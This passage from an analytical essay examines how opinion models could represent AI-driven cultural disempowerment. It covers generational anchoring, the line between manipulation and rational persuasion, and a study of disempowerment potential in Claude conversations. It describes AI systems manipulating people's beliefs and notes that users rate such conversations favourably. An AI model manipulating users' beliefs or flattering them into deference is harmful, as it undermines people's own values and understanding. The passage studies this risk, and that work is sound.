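Jedlička and *Memetic Capture* in effect disagree about the size of $m$. *Memetic Capture* argues that cultural disempowerment is hidden from the people it affects, because they judge their culture by values it gave them. If they never feel a loss, $m$ is close to zero. The evidence from real audiences is mixed. Hostile Ukrainians resisted Russian television, but chatbots persuaded people despite making false claims. Resistance is probably stronger when people recognise a source as an opponent.

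### What opinion models leave out

Opinion models are useful as a cultural component because they explain how control over sources, feeds or conversations could change support. They also predict observable signs, such as whether opinion moves back after a source disappears. But they have no process that creates new values, since agents can only take positions the modeller has provided.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that AI is changing how cultural traits arise, how they pass between people and which ones survive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes generative AI as an independent source of innovation. Opinion models cover parts of how traits spread and survive, so they can represent an AI system that promotes one side of a debate, but not one that invents a new ideology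 or changes what the debate is about.

Most of these models also keep the same people forever, which matters for a process that could take decades. Suppose that each person's anchor stays fixed for life, but young adults replace 1.5 percent of the population each year and take the current average opinion as their anchor. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example, anchoring is 0.05 and the source gets a tenth of the remaining attention, with each step lasting a year. The source's long-run weight can then exceed 0.66 because the anchors gradually follow it, and the public's distance from the source halves about every 70 years. With anchoring of 0.3, halving takes about 240 years. Fixed individual anchors would therefore slow capture across generations but not prevent it, unless parents, schools or experience gave young people views of their own.

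Within the cultural component, an opinion model is best suited to modelling how control over sources affects support for existing institutions over a few years or perhaps decades. A model covering a longer period would also need transmission between generations, as in Bisin and Verdier's model, and a separate variable for what people know. New values may be impossible to predict with equations, so a modeller might have to introduce them as outside events and test how the rest of the system responds.

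### Capture or a change of mind?

People may stop supporting a rule because a source has manipulated them, or because they have learned that the rule does not work. In an opinion model, both appear as the same fall in support.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far an AI system may move a person's preferences from where they would be under a baseline. The limit covers both the total divergence over a period and the change in any one step. But a public that moves from 20 to 59 because of accurate medical evidence diverges as much as one that makes the same move because of repeated falsehoods. The paper also acknowledges that the right baseline depends on cultural context. If AI reaches everyone, there will be no unaffected population from which to get a baseline.

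The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulation works without the person's full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. Representing someone's opinion as a number leaves out how honest the source was and whether the person understood its influence.

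Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such differences in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Changing behaviour or deferring to advice does not count by itself. Because the researchers usually couldn't see what users valued or did outside the chat, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example by looking for users who let the AI make moral judgements for them. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

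Approval ratings are a poor test of capture, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Such regret is better evidence that the messages did not express their values, but people whose values had changed completely would have no reason to feel it.

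A larger model would therefore need at least one variable besides opinion, such as how accurate people's beliefs are or how readily people revise them when the evidence changes. Two populations could give the same survey answers today even though only one would still change its mind if its main source turned out to be wrong.
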